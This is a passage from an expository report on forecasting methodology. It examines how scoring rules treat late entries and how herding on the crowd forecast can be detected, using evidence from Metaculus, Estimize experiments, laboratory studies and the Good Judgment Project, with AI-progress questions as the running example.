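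Each person's share of the prize money was their take divided by everyone's combined take. The score was the time average of ln(f/m), summed over all questions, where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and m is the median forecast. Days without a forecast counted as 0, as if the person had entered the median.

Metaculus (2022) works through a tournament with three questions, each scheduled for four days, and a $1,000 prize pool:

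| Forecaster | Score | Coverage | Take | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | 83% | 0.66 | $108 |
| B | +1.85 | 75% | 4.78 | $779 |
| C | −0.89 | 67% | 0.27 | $45 |

The remaining $68 goes to a simulated bot that copies the median. Forecaster B enters two of the three questions a day late but is by far the most accurate. Forecaster A has the highest coverage but gets about a seventh of B's prize.

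Entering every question halfway through halves a forecaster's take. To make up for this, they need to raise their total score by ln 2, or 0.69. With three questions, that means 0.23 more on each, which is hard. But the score is summed over all questions, so it grows with their number, while coverage can never exceed 100%. In a 30-question tournament, an extra 0.023 per question is enough, which is roughly the gain from giving the actual outcome 80% instead of 78%. The penalty for lateness was therefore weakest in the tournaments with the most questions.

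Organizers could also decide which days counted toward coverage, and some counted only the hidden period. Metaculus replaced the prize rule in March 2024, but its medals still depend partly on coverage. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the Peer Accuracy ranking divides the sum of a person's Peer scores by their total coverage, so that a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood. If someone's total coverage is below 30 questions' worth, the ranking divides by 30 instead.

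Dividing by coverage removes most of the penalty for entering late. A person who forecasts on 100 questions, but only for the last fifth of each, has a total coverage of 20. The divisor is at least 30, which cuts their result by a third. With 150 such questions, their coverage reaches 30 and they lose nothing. The Peer score is still less generous to latecomers than the plain Brier score because it compares people on the same days. A late forecaster gains nothing if the question has become easier for everyone.

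### Counting later days more

All the time-averaged rules in the table for Erin and Lee weight each day equally. Schuler and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that later days should count more. They define foresight as the ability to predict accurately, where accuracy "becomes continuously more important over time". Their measure of it is the time-weighted Brier score:

Time-weighted Brier = Σ wₜBₜ / Σ wₜ

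The weight wₜ can follow any pattern that rises from each day to the next. Days without a forecast get the even-split score of 1 − 1/C. The authors consider four patterns, each suited to questions on which information arrives in a different way:

- Linear weights (t) fit a steady flow of news, as with a stock price at the end of the day.
- Square-root weights (√t) fit questions on which news keeps arriving but adds less and less, as in the vote count of an election.
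- Logistic weights jump halfway through and fit a business decision announced before the question's scheduled end.
- Exponential weights (e^t) fit a football match that stays 0–0 until the last minutes.

Here is how Erin and Lee do under each pattern:

| Weights | Share of weight on days 1–80 | Erin | Lee | Erin's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 0.272 | 0.416 | 0.144 |
| Square root | 72% | 0.252 | 0.381 | 0.129 |
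| Linear | 64% | 0.234 | 0.349 | 0.115 |
| Logistic | 60% | 0.225 | 0.334 | 0.109 |
| Exponential | about 0% | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.000 |

Linear weights, which the authors recommend as the default, cut Erin's lead by a fifth. Exponential weights eliminate it because they put 63% of the weight on the last day.

Forecasters never gain by waiting under any of these patterns, for the same reason as with equal weights, but they lose less if they do wait. Someone who skips the first 30 days of a 100-day question misses 30% of the total weight if all days count equally and 9% if the weights rise linearly.

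The 2025 rule also drops the main aim of the 2020 one. In the two-day example with the two poor forecasters, linear weights and the even-split penalty give 1.125 to the person who entered on day 1 and 0.917 to the one who waited. This puts the one who waited ahead, which Schuler and colleagues called a flaw five years earlier. It happens because a day without a forecast now scores only 0.5, so anyone whose forecast is worse than a coin flip would have done better not to enter it. The advantage of the lighter penalty is that people have no reason to enter placeholders.

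Because the weights are fixed in advance, the rule is proper as long as the length of the question is fixed too. The paper's formula divides by the total weight of the days on which a question was open for forecasting. If a platform applied it as written to questions that can resolve early, forecasters would again have an incentive to exaggerate, and rising weights would strengthen that incentive. In the earlier example of a one-year question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks, linear weights counted by the week would raise the best first forecast from 74% to 98%. The remedy is again to count every day the question was scheduled to be open.

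### Testing the weights

Schuler and colleagues first tested the scores on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. Each simulated tournament had 200 forecasters and 10 yes/no questions, each open for 90 days. The average probability that a forecaster gave to the true outcome on day t was

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(θ − δ + τₜ)))

where θ is the forecaster's foresight, δ is the difficulty of the question, λ is how much skill matters on it, and τₜ is how much easier the question has become by day t. With δ and λ both at 1, an average forecaster (θ = 0) starts at 27% and a good one (θ = 1) at 50%. By the time τ reaches 2, they are at 73% and 88%.

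The researchers varied which of the four curves the questions followed as they became easier, how often forecasters held back for strategic reasons, and how often forecasters entered late for other reasons, such as lack of time. The last two each had a high and a low setting. The researchers simulated 1,000 tournaments for each of the 16 combinations and checked how closely each score matched the forecasters' true foresight.

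The plain Brier score did worst in every combination. The scores that count missing days differed little on average, but linear, square-root and logistic weights gave more consistent results than equal or exponential ones. Matching the weights to the way information arrived did not matter, and the linear score did well even when news arrived in a rush at the end.

These results depend on the main simulation's assumption that people with more foresight also tend to enter earlier, hold back less and update more often, with correlations of about 0.5. When the researchers set those correlations to zero, the three weighted scores lost their advantage, even over the plain Brier score. The researchers suggest that the weighted scores get some of their information about skill from when people enter, which becomes noise if timing is unrelated to skill.

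For forecasts about AI, that assumption could easily be wrong. The people with the best information may be engineers or evaluators who visit a forecasting site twice a year, and a late-entry penalty would make them look less skilled than they are.

The second test used real data from the Good Judgment Project's four seasons, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions that were open for 112 days on average. The scores that count missing days were almost interchangeable, with regression weights of 0.94 to 1.00 when the researchers used one to predict another. The weight between the equal-weight score with the even-split penalty and the linear score was 0.99, not significantly different from 1. The plain Brier score was much less closely related to the others, with weights of 0.63 to 0.69. Counting missing days therefore makes a large difference to a score, while the way it weights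 the days makes very little.

The same data cast doubt on two of the project's best-known methods, probability training and teamwork. Forecasters who had taken the training and those who worked in teams had better plain Brier scores than others, but neither group had a significant advantage on the scores that count missing days. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings take time, so these forecasters may have been slower to enter or update.

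That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They could also have missed a small benefit, because they checked 29 variables for each score and used very wide confidence intervals (99.92%) to avoid chance findings. Atanasov and colleagues, who also used the mean daily Brier score, did find a benefit from training in a smaller group of the project's forecasters. It is safer to conclude that training improves people's forecasts, and that its effect on how promptly they make them is unknown.

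The researchers chose between the weighted scores by checking which one most clearly separated superforecasters working in elite teams from everyone else. The linear score separated them best, giving superforecasters an advantage of 0.85, compared with about 0.56 on the plain Brier score. But it beat the equal-weight score with the even-split penalty by only 0.07. This is weak support for linear weights, because superforecasters were unusually active as well as accurate. A score that gives more weight to the final weeks would favor people who kept updating, even if they were no better at predicting far in advance.

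### Luck or lead time

The disagreement about weights is clearest when two people are right at different times. Suppose that on another 100-day question, Kim gives the true outcome 80% for 50 days and then drops to 40%, while Sam starts at 40% and rises to 80% on day 51. Both score 0.40 if all days count equally. With linear weights, Sam scores 0.242 and Kim 0.558.

Schuler and colleagues think this order is right. They argue that predicting gets easier as information accumulates, so someone who was right at the start and wrong at the end was probably lucky. A forecaster with foresight would have kept the correct forecast. They acknowledge the objection that an accurate early forecast may be worth more because decisions rest on it. They reply that only skill leads to good decisions consistently, since lucky early forecasts will be followed by unlucky ones, and that managers often reverse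 good decisions when later forecasts are wrong.

The argument from luck is reasonable for a single question, but luck averages out over many questions, whatever the weights. If Kim is right early on 70 questions out of 100 and others are right early on 50, the difference probably isn't chance, yet a score with rising weights would give Kim little credit for it. The point about reversed decisions holds only if the decision-maker can still change course. If preparing for an event takes 60 days, a forecast on day 90 can't help, however accurate it is.

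A platform that cared mainly about lead time could use falling weights instead, such as 100 for the first day and 1 for the last. Because these weights are also fixed in advance, honest forecasting would still be the best strategy. They would exactly reverse Kim's and Sam's scores, and would increase Erin's lead over Lee from 0.144 to 0.173. But they would make the ranking noisier, because it would depend more on the days when least was known.

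Rising weights are a poor fit for questions about AI progress in particular. With linear weights, the first four weeks of Metaculus' FrontierMath question, when o3 set its record, would have made up about 0.5% of the total weight, compared with 7% if all days counted equally. Rising weights also change the reward for reporting news promptly. On a one-year question, updating a day sooner would earn about a sixth as much as with equal weights on day 30, and almost twice as much on day 335.

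If the aim is only to identify skilled forecasters, an imputed score may not be necessary. The 2020 note by Schuler and colleagues proposes a statistical model of the kind used in educational testing. It estimates how easy each question is, how much easier it gets as its resolution approaches, and how much skill helps on it. It estimates each person's skill from the forecasts they made, allowing for when they made them. Someone who enters 80% with 20 days left would get less credit than someone who does so with 90 days left, and nobody would get a made-up score for the days before they entered. The model would be hard to use for prizes, though, because forecasters couldn't work out in advance what an entry would earn them.

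None of these scores depends on why Kim dropped from 80% to 40%. Kim may have been guessing all along, or may have had good evidence and abandoned it after seeing that everyone else was at 40%.

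## What herding is and how it can be detected

Kim's drop from 80% to 40% counts as herding only if Kim's evidence still justified a higher forecast. If the other forecasters knew things that Kim did not, Kim was right to move toward their forecasts. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what forecast Kim should have made by combining both sources of information as accurately as possible.

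Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, give a benchmark for numerical forecasts. A forecaster has private evidence that points to a value x and public information that points to a value y. Each has a precision, τₓ and τᵧ, which is one divided by its variance. The most accurate forecast weights each value by its precision:

Honest forecast = (τₓx + τᵧy) / (τₓ + τᵧ)

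Suppose forecasters are asked what score the best AI model will reach on a benchmark by the end of the year. Public information, including the crowd forecast, points to 40%. One forecaster has watched an unreleased model work, and that evidence points to 64%. If the public and private evidence are equally precise, the honest forecast is 52%. The forecaster is herding if they enter 44% and exaggerating if they enter 58%.

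### What only looks like herding

Learning from other people also moves forecasts toward the crowd. If the forecaster's private evidence were only a quarter as precise as the public information, the honest forecast would be about 45%. Two people could therefore both forecast 45% when only one of them was herding, and nobody could tell which without knowing how good their evidence was.

Forecasts may also move together because forecasters read the same news. When a company announces a benchmark record, hundreds of people may raise their forecasts without looking at one another's. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a discussion paper from the New York Fed, criticizes earlier research for counting any clustering of trades as herding when traders may have reacted to the same announcement. AI models trained on similar data can likewise make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers.

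Someone who copies a forecast to save effort isn't herding if they have no evidence of their own to ignore, but the crowd can lose the research they would otherwise have done.

Anchoring is harder to separate from herding. It occurs when a number that a person has just seen, such as the current record or their own forecast from last month, pulls their estimate toward it, whether or not the number is informative. When that number is the crowd forecast, the result fits the definition of herding, even if the forecaster has no wish to agree with anyone. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the crowd forecast removes the anchor but does little for an analyst who knows the prevailing view from elsewhere and is afraid to contradict it.

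### Information cascades

People can end up ignoring their own evidence without making any mistake. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper the same year. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain the idea with a model that has four premises:

- People act one after another.
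- Each has one piece of private evidence, and everyone's evidence is equally reliable.
- Each sees what earlier people did, but not the evidence behind it.
- Only two actions are possible.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to prepare for a new AI capability that has a 50% chance of arriving. Each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. Ann's evidence is positive, so Ann prepares. Bob can infer Ann's evidence from this decision. If Bob's evidence is also positive, Bob prepares. If it is negative, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and Bob tosses a coin.

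Now suppose Carol sees that both Ann and Bob have prepared. The capability has a 57% chance of arriving if Carol's own evidence is negative and an 88% chance if it is positive, so Carol prepares either way. Others therefore can't infer Carol's evidence from this choice, and the next person is in the same position as Carol. A hundred people may prepare based only on what Ann and Bob knew.

This is an information cascade, in which a person's best action does not depend on their private evidence. In the example, cascades settle on the right action 75% of the time, barely better than Ann alone. If everyone could see all the evidence, the group would eventually be almost certain to choose the right action. If people in Bob's position followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, their own choices would be just as accurate, and cascades would settle on the right action 84% of the time.

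Banerjee called this herding, but Carol is not herding in the sense used here, because relying on Ann and Bob gives Carol the best chance of being right. The people who come later are worse off because they never learn what Carol knew.

Forecasting platforms mostly avoid cascades because people enter probabilities instead of choosing between two actions. Carol would enter 57% or 88%, depending on her evidence, and the next person could work out that evidence from the number. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that no cascade forms as long as even a small change in someone's evidence changes what they do.

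Herding can return when forecasters can give only coarse answers. Suppose they can enter only 0%, 50% or 100%, the score is the squared error, and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first person would choose 50% whichever way their evidence points, because the expected penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for following the evidence. Everyone else would do the same. If the evidence is right only 51% of the time, this happens even with 49 evenly spaced options, because the nearest option to 51% is 50%. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% could therefore hide a lot of weak evidence that would matter if combined.

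In Banerjee's model, cascades form even though people can choose any number between 0 and 1, because only exactly the right number earns anything. Copying someone's number is therefore better than adjusting it slightly. A proper scoring rule gives credit for coming close, so it does not create this incentive.

Cascades are probably a bigger danger among the companies and governments that use the forecasts than among forecasters, since users often face a yes-or-no decision about whether to act. These cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. One public result about as informative as a single person's private evidence can be enough to break them.

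### Reputation

Herding can also come from a wish to look well informed. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, two managers make investment decisions in turn, and each cares only about how well informed their employer thinks they are. The model assumes that well-informed managers tend to receive the same evidence, whereas poorly informed ones do not. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one of them is poorly informed, so the second manager copies the first regardless of their own evidence. Marinovic and colleagues note that later work produced the same result without that assumption.

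Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found that a forecaster can have a reason to shade a forecast toward the public figure even when there is nobody to copy. In the benchmark example, the public figure was 40% and the honest forecast is 52%. An evaluator who expects honesty can infer from these that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 64%. But the forecaster expects the actual score to be about 52%, so that evidence would look about 12 points off. If the forecaster enters 46% instead, the evaluator will infer private evidence of 52%, which matches the score the forecaster expects.

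Evaluators who understand this incentive will stop taking forecasts at face value. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts then become imprecise rather than shaded. Forecasters can credibly convey whether their evidence points up or down, but not how strongly. That would be a serious problem for a warning system, which has to distinguish mild surprises from alarming ones.

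The argument depends on someone judging the forecaster's private evidence, as a client might when assessing an analyst, or a journalist when assessing an AI researcher. A platform that uses a proper scoring rule scores only the forecast, so the incentive to herd should be weaker there. If the platform also offers a large prize to the winner, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate instead. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced financial analysts herded more, which fits the theory because those analysts still have a reputation to earn.

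### A model of herding in probability forecasts

People may also simply prefer to be near others, for whatever reason. Jia, Keppo and Satopää (2023), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, model this preference for forecasters who report a whole probability distribution, as they do on Metaculus's numerical questions. Each forecaster tries to minimize

(1 − r) × forecasting error + r × distance from the other forecasts

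The herding parameter r runs from 0 (only accuracy matters) to 1 (only similarity matters). Accuracy is measured by the error, which is the log score with its sign reversed. Similarity is measured by the distance, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the other forecasters' distributions.

Everyone expects the others to behave the same way. In the only equilibrium, the center of each forecast is

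Mean = [(1 − r)τₓx + τᵧy] / [(1 − r)τₓ + τᵧ]

This is the honest forecast with the weight on private evidence multiplied by 1 − r. Forecasters can't see one another's private evidence, so the best way to get close to the others' forecasts is to rely more on the public information they all share.

When private and public information are equally precise, the weight on private evidence is (1 − r)/(2 − r). The table applies this to the benchmark example, assuming each source has a standard deviation of 20 points. It shows the forecast of a typical forecaster, whose private evidence points to 64%.

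| Herding parameter r | Weight on private evidence | Center of forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of a score above 50% | Chance of a score above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 52% | 14 points | 56% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 48% | 17 points | 45% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 44% | 19 points | 38% | 3.1% |

If the new evidence reaches all the forecasters, the crowd forecast rises from 40% to 52% without herding, to 48% when r is 0.5 and to 44% when r is 0.8. Suppose a government has agreed to act once the crowd forecast reaches a 50% chance of a score above 50%. Honest forecasters would trigger action, but forecasters with an r of 0.5 would not, even though they have the same evidence.

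Herding also makes forecasters state more uncertainty than they feel. A narrow distribution centered away from everyone else's would score very badly if the others were right, so forecasters widen their distributions to cover the others' forecasts. In the example, herding slightly raises the stated chance of an extreme score but lowers the stated chance of a moderately high one. A warning system that tracks only the center of the forecast would miss this.

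Herding is only part of the reason the crowd moves so little. If 100 forecasters had independent evidence averaging 64%, the best estimate from all of it would be almost 64%, but the average of their honest forecasts is only 52%. Each forecaster is right to give the shared public information half the weight, but averaging the forecasts counts that information 100 times.

Jia and colleagues estimated r from surveys of professional economic forecasters by the European Central Bank and the Philadelphia Fed. It averaged about 0.19, meaning that forecasters put about 19% of their effort into making their forecasts similar to others'. If private and public information were equally precise, an r of 0.19 would reduce the weight on private evidence only from 50% to 45%. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019.

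The estimate depends on the model being right, and the evidence for that is mixed. Satopää, Jia and Keppo's slides on the study compare the herding model with one without herding by testing how well each predicts left-out forecasts. The herding model did better on only 45% of 471 forecasting tasks from the European survey and 57% of 232 from the American one. Where the estimated r was above 0.3, it did better on 79% of the European tasks and 90% of the American ones. This suggests that strong herding occurs in some periods but not in many others.

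It is also unclear whether people herd more on long-range questions, which include many of the most important ones about AI. The slides report less herding in forecasts four or five years ahead, whereas Marinovic and colleagues cite a study in which analysts herded more at longer horizons.

In an earlier model of single-number forecasts, by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, releasing poor public information could make forecasts worse if people herded strongly. Jia and colleagues find that this no longer holds when people report full distributions, which is reassuring for publishing benchmark results. Their model covers one round of forecasting, but *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* (Keppo and Satopää, 2024) extends the approach to people who receive partly overlapping information over time.

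### The sign test

Researchers rarely know what forecasters privately believe, so they look for traces of herding in the errors. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed the most widely used test. It starts from the fact that an honest forecaster's median is as likely to be too high as too low, whether it is above or below the crowd forecast. The test statistic is

S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the crowd that prove too high + share of forecasts below the crowd that prove too low)

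Honest forecasts give an S of 0.5. Herding pulls forecasts toward the crowd's, so forecasts above the crowd's tend to be too low and those below it too high, and S falls below 0.5. Exaggeration pushes S above 0.5. In the model by Jia and colleagues, with equally precise information and a crowd forecast equal to the public figure, S would be 0.40 when r is 0.5 and 0.31 when r is 0.8.

Averaging the two shares protects the test from shocks that affect everyone. If AI progress is unexpectedly fast, fewer of the forecasts above the crowd will prove too high, but more of those below it will prove too low, and the two changes offset each other. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) point out in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States* that general optimism or pessimism cancels out in the same way.

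Most results from the test do not show herding. Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts exaggerate, overshooting the crowd forecast in the direction of their private information. Pierdzioch and colleagues found the same in more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts. In Canada and the United States, more exaggeration was associated with less accuracy.

The test needs a lot of data to detect mild herding. With an r of 0.19, S would be about 0.47, and reaching statistical significance would take forecasts on roughly 870 independent questions. Adding forecasters on the same question helps much less, because they all share one outcome. With 33 questions, S would have to be below 0.33 to be significant, so the test would detect only extreme herding.

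The test also doesn't work on yes/no questions. The outcome is either 0% or 100%, so every forecast in between is too high if the answer is No and too low if it is Yes. A researcher can instead check whether events happen more often than forecast when the forecast is above the crowd's, and less often than forecast when it is below.

### Carelessness and timing

Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows that random error can distort the results of the sign test and similar tests. If someone carelessly enters a number 5 points too high, the entry is more likely both to be above the crowd and to prove too high, which looks like exaggeration.

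Another test is whether forecasters who were above the crowd later revise downward. The careless forecaster does so when correcting the mistake, which looks like herding. The same mistake therefore leads to opposite conclusions in the two tests, although the forecaster ignored the crowd. Clements applied several tests to US forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 and found no support for herding.

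Another problem is that surveys collect forecasts at about the same time, so a participant may not know the current crowd forecast. If a researcher assumes that they do, the revision test can indicate herding among people who are entirely independent. An independent forecast differs from the average largely because of error in that person's private evidence. When the facts come out, the error disappears and the forecast moves back toward the others.

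In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt tested for herding in forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, mostly from banks, between 1995 and 2024. The revision test pointed to herding in 86% of cases when they used the current crowd forecast, but in only 44% when they used an earlier one that forecasters could have seen. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, exaggeration in about 31% and herding in about 18%. They attribute most of the differences between forecasters to differing views and noise.

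Forecasting platforms have an advantage in detecting herding because their timestamps can show exactly what the crowd forecast was when each person made an entry, although not whether the person looked at it.

### Weights, clusters and inherited errors

A more direct approach is to estimate how much weight people give to their own information. Clements examines a version that predicts each new forecast from the same person's previous forecast and an earlier crowd forecast. A positive weight on the crowd forecast suggests imitation, but giving it weight can also be justified, because someone who hasn't checked the news for a month should learn from people who have.

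The correct weight depends on how good each person's evidence is, which researchers know only in experiments where they hand out the evidence themselves. Real data can be misleading. In an example from slides by Satopää and colleagues, forecasters with an r of 0.1 can produce the same pattern of forecasts on one question as forecasters with an r of 0.31 whose private evidence is more than twice as precise. With single-number forecasts alone, there are infinitely many possible explanations. Asking for full distributions on several questions solves the problem, provided the model is right and r is the same on each question.

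Clustering is easier to measure than to interpret. Some researchers have treated closely bunched forecasts with large errors as a sign of herding. Marinovic and colleagues object that honest forecasts look the same when forecasters have little private information about something very uncertain. This could easily be true of AI questions whose answers depend on unreleased models. A spike of entries exactly at the displayed crowd forecast is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that the copiers had any information of their own worth reporting.

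*Do financial analysts herd* checks whether the spread of forecasts shrinks as more forecasters join. In theory, this happens only if forecasters gain by making similar forecasts. The study finds strong evidence that financial analysts have an incentive to herd, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues found exaggeration in the same profession. The two results are hard to reconcile and show how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of test.

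Herding should also cause later forecasts to repeat earlier errors. If the first few entries on a question are 10 points too low, later ones will be too low as well. But independent forecasters can also share an error for months because they all lack the same fact, such as the existence of a much stronger model inside a company. Allayioti and Garratt found that errors persisted from one period to the next in forecasts one and three months ahead, but they caution that either herding or slow updating could explain this.

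Running the same question in several separate groups avoids this difficulty. All the groups would lack the same facts, so if their forecasts settled on different values, the likely cause would be chance differences among the early forecasts. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which people in separate music markets downloaded songs after seeing what others had chosen. The markets' popularity rankings had little in common.

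Ordinary platform records contain only one history of each question, so they can't show what people would have entered without seeing the crowd forecast. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* therefore uses randomized experiments on Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings.

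## What happens when forecasters can see the crowd forecast

### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

Estimize lets anyone forecast the earnings per share that a company is about to report, and averages the entries into a crowd forecast. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, by the finance researchers Zhi Da and Xing Huang, covers 38,115 forecasts on 2,147 quarterly earnings releases between March 2012 and March 2015. A third of the 2,516 forecasters were financial analysts. Most of the rest were students or worked in other industries.

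Each release had a page showing the company's past earnings, the crowd forecast and every individual forecast. Estimize logged what its users looked at, so Da and Huang knew who had viewed that page for more than five seconds before forecasting. On a typical release, about 36% of the forecasts came from people who had done so.

Looking at the crowd forecast made individuals more accurate but made the crowd forecast worse. Forecasts by people who had looked missed by about 0.7 cents less than other forecasts on the same release, or by 0.3 cents less after allowing for differences between individuals. Da and Huang estimate that the crowd forecast's error was 3.8 cents larger on a release where everyone had looked than on one where nobody had, which is a big difference because the median error was 3 cents.

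They also averaged the two groups' forecasts separately for each release. The average from people who had not looked at the crowd forecast was more accurate on 59% of releases, even though the people who had looked were individually more accurate on 54% of releases.

### How both effects can hold at once

The two results fit together because of an identity that holds for any set of numerical forecasts:

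Squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. The crowd forecast can get worse while its members' forecasts get better, if diversity falls by more than the members' average squared error.

Suppose the best AI model will score 50% on a benchmark, and four forecasters privately estimate 30%, 50%, 65% and 60%. In one version, they enter those numbers independently. In the other, they enter forecasts in turn, and each person after the first enters the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the earlier entries.

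| | Forecasts entered | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30, 50, 65, 60 | 181.25 | 179.69 | 1.56 |
| In turn, seeing earlier entries | 30, 40, 50, 50 | 125.00 | 68.75 | 56.25 |

The forecasters who can see earlier entries are more accurate on average, but their crowd forecast is 42.5% instead of 51.25%. The first person's estimate influences all the later ones, so it gets 55% of the weight in the crowd forecast instead of 25%. Similarly, on Estimize, late forecasts were more likely to err in the same direction as the early ones when more of them came from people who had looked at the page.

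Da and Huang estimated how much weight people gave their own information compared with the weight that would have made their forecasts most accurate. Their figures imply about 1.7 times that weight for people who had not looked at the crowd forecast and 1.2 times for those who had. The people who looked were therefore not necessarily herding in the strict sense of underusing their own information. Both groups relied on their own information too much for their individual accuracy, but this helped the crowd forecast, because the average then contained more of what each person knew.

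### The blind experiments

These comparisons could mislead if people look at the page mainly when they know little. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran experiments with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, Estimize hid the crowd forecast and all individual forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. These users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts.

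Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by a user who saw the normal page. Individually, the blind forecasts were about 0.2 cents less accurate, but their average was more accurate on 62 of 103 releases. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this result. An ordinary binomial test gives about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence for the effect.

The pilot experiment, on 13 stocks, also compared each user's forecasts before and after seeing the full page. The page appeared as soon as the user entered a blind forecast, and the user could then revise it. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones on 10 stocks, less accurate on two and tied on one. But taken individually, the blind forecasts were less accurate on 10 of the 13 stocks.

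Counting wins overstates the benefit of hiding the crowd forecast. On Apple, the two averages differed by a hundredth of a cent. Across this small sample, the ten wins reduced the error by 3.2 cents in total, but the two losses, mostly on the drug company Gilead, increased it by the same amount, so the average error did not fall.

The experiments convinced Estimize, which since November 2015 has hidden other people's forecasts from users until they enter their own. Before the experiments, its crowd forecast beat Wall Street's 57% of the time. In the year after the switch, it did so 64% of the time for the same stocks. The gain was smaller, and not statistically significant, on releases with more than 30 forecasts. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the quality of Wall Street's forecasts, but the result is consistent with the experiments.

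Da and Huang also found that people gave their own information even less weight when influential users had already forecast, which matters for any site with well-known forecasters. They measured influence by how often users viewed one another's forecasts, and users with good records were no more influential than others. When influential users raised the crowd forecast on a day when the company's stock fell, which suggested that they were wrong, the final crowd forecast tended to be less accurate.

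### Laboratory experiments

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer, each member's answer or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so agreeing earned them nothing.

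The students' guesses converged when they could see others' answers. The accuracy of the group's average barely changed, and if anything improved slightly. The researchers used the geometric mean because some guesses were many times larger than others. The title's claim that influence undermines the crowd therefore rests on two other findings. The true answer ended up near the edge of the group's range instead of the middle, and students became more confident even though the group was no more accurate.

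Both changes would mislead a decision-maker who treats the spread of forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. If forecasts of a benchmark score narrow from 20–70% to 40–50% because people have seen one another's numbers, a score of 65% will seem less likely than before, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the students' individual answers had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and pointed out that this follows from the identity above. If diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error must fall. They were concerned about an outsider who consults a team of confident experts with slightly different opinions and assumes that the truth lies somewhere between them.

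Other experiments found that influence can improve the average itself. Becker and Brackbill report that it reliably does so in decentralized networks, where no participant has much more influence than the others. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarizes the experiment, in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates got worse in centralized networks. The average can improve if the people with the best estimates revise them the least, because everyone else then moves toward those estimates.

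Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile such findings in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the estimates people start with. When a few initial guesses are wildly high, they dominate the average, and the group becomes more accurate if some members have more influence than others. When the guesses are spread more evenly, concentrating influence in this way makes the group less accurate.

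This gives some reason to prefer independent forecasts on yes/no questions, where nobody can pull the average far off by entering a probability above 100%. The median, which Metaculus uses, also removes most of the effect of outliers. Letting forecasters influence each other might be more useful on open-ended questions, such as how much computing power a company will use to train its next model, where people can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. None of the four experiments was about AI, so this is an extrapolation.

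Showing people only the average does not seem to solve the problem. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw all the other estimates or only an average. In the Zurich experiment, the true answer ended up further from the center of the estimates when students saw only the average.

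### Decades of watching the consensus

Professional economists have watched one another's forecasts for decades, far longer than the hour or so that laboratory groups see each other's answers. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, studied a long-running newsletter that publishes US economic forecasts. Between 1977 and 2011, the variance of its members' forecasts of economic growth fell by more than 70%, and the average forecast became less accurate 18 to 24 months ahead.

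A more predictable economy would have reduced both disagreement and errors, so Ferderer and Freedman suspect herding. They suggest that forecasters increasingly shared computer models and economic theories. One firm encouraged users of its model to start from the newsletter's average forecast. Ferderer and Freedman describe their evidence on causes as largely anecdotal, and the 2008 recession, which most forecasters missed, may account for some of the late errors. But long-range AI forecasts could plausibly show the same pattern, since many people could extrapolate the same published trend and so agree closely.

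### Sharing in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project seems to offer the strongest evidence for sharing. In its first year, the project randomly assigned forecasters to work in different ways (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some worked alone and saw nobody else's forecasts. Others worked alone but could see the distribution of the others' forecasts. A third group worked in online teams of up to 25 people, who could discuss the questions and share news articles.

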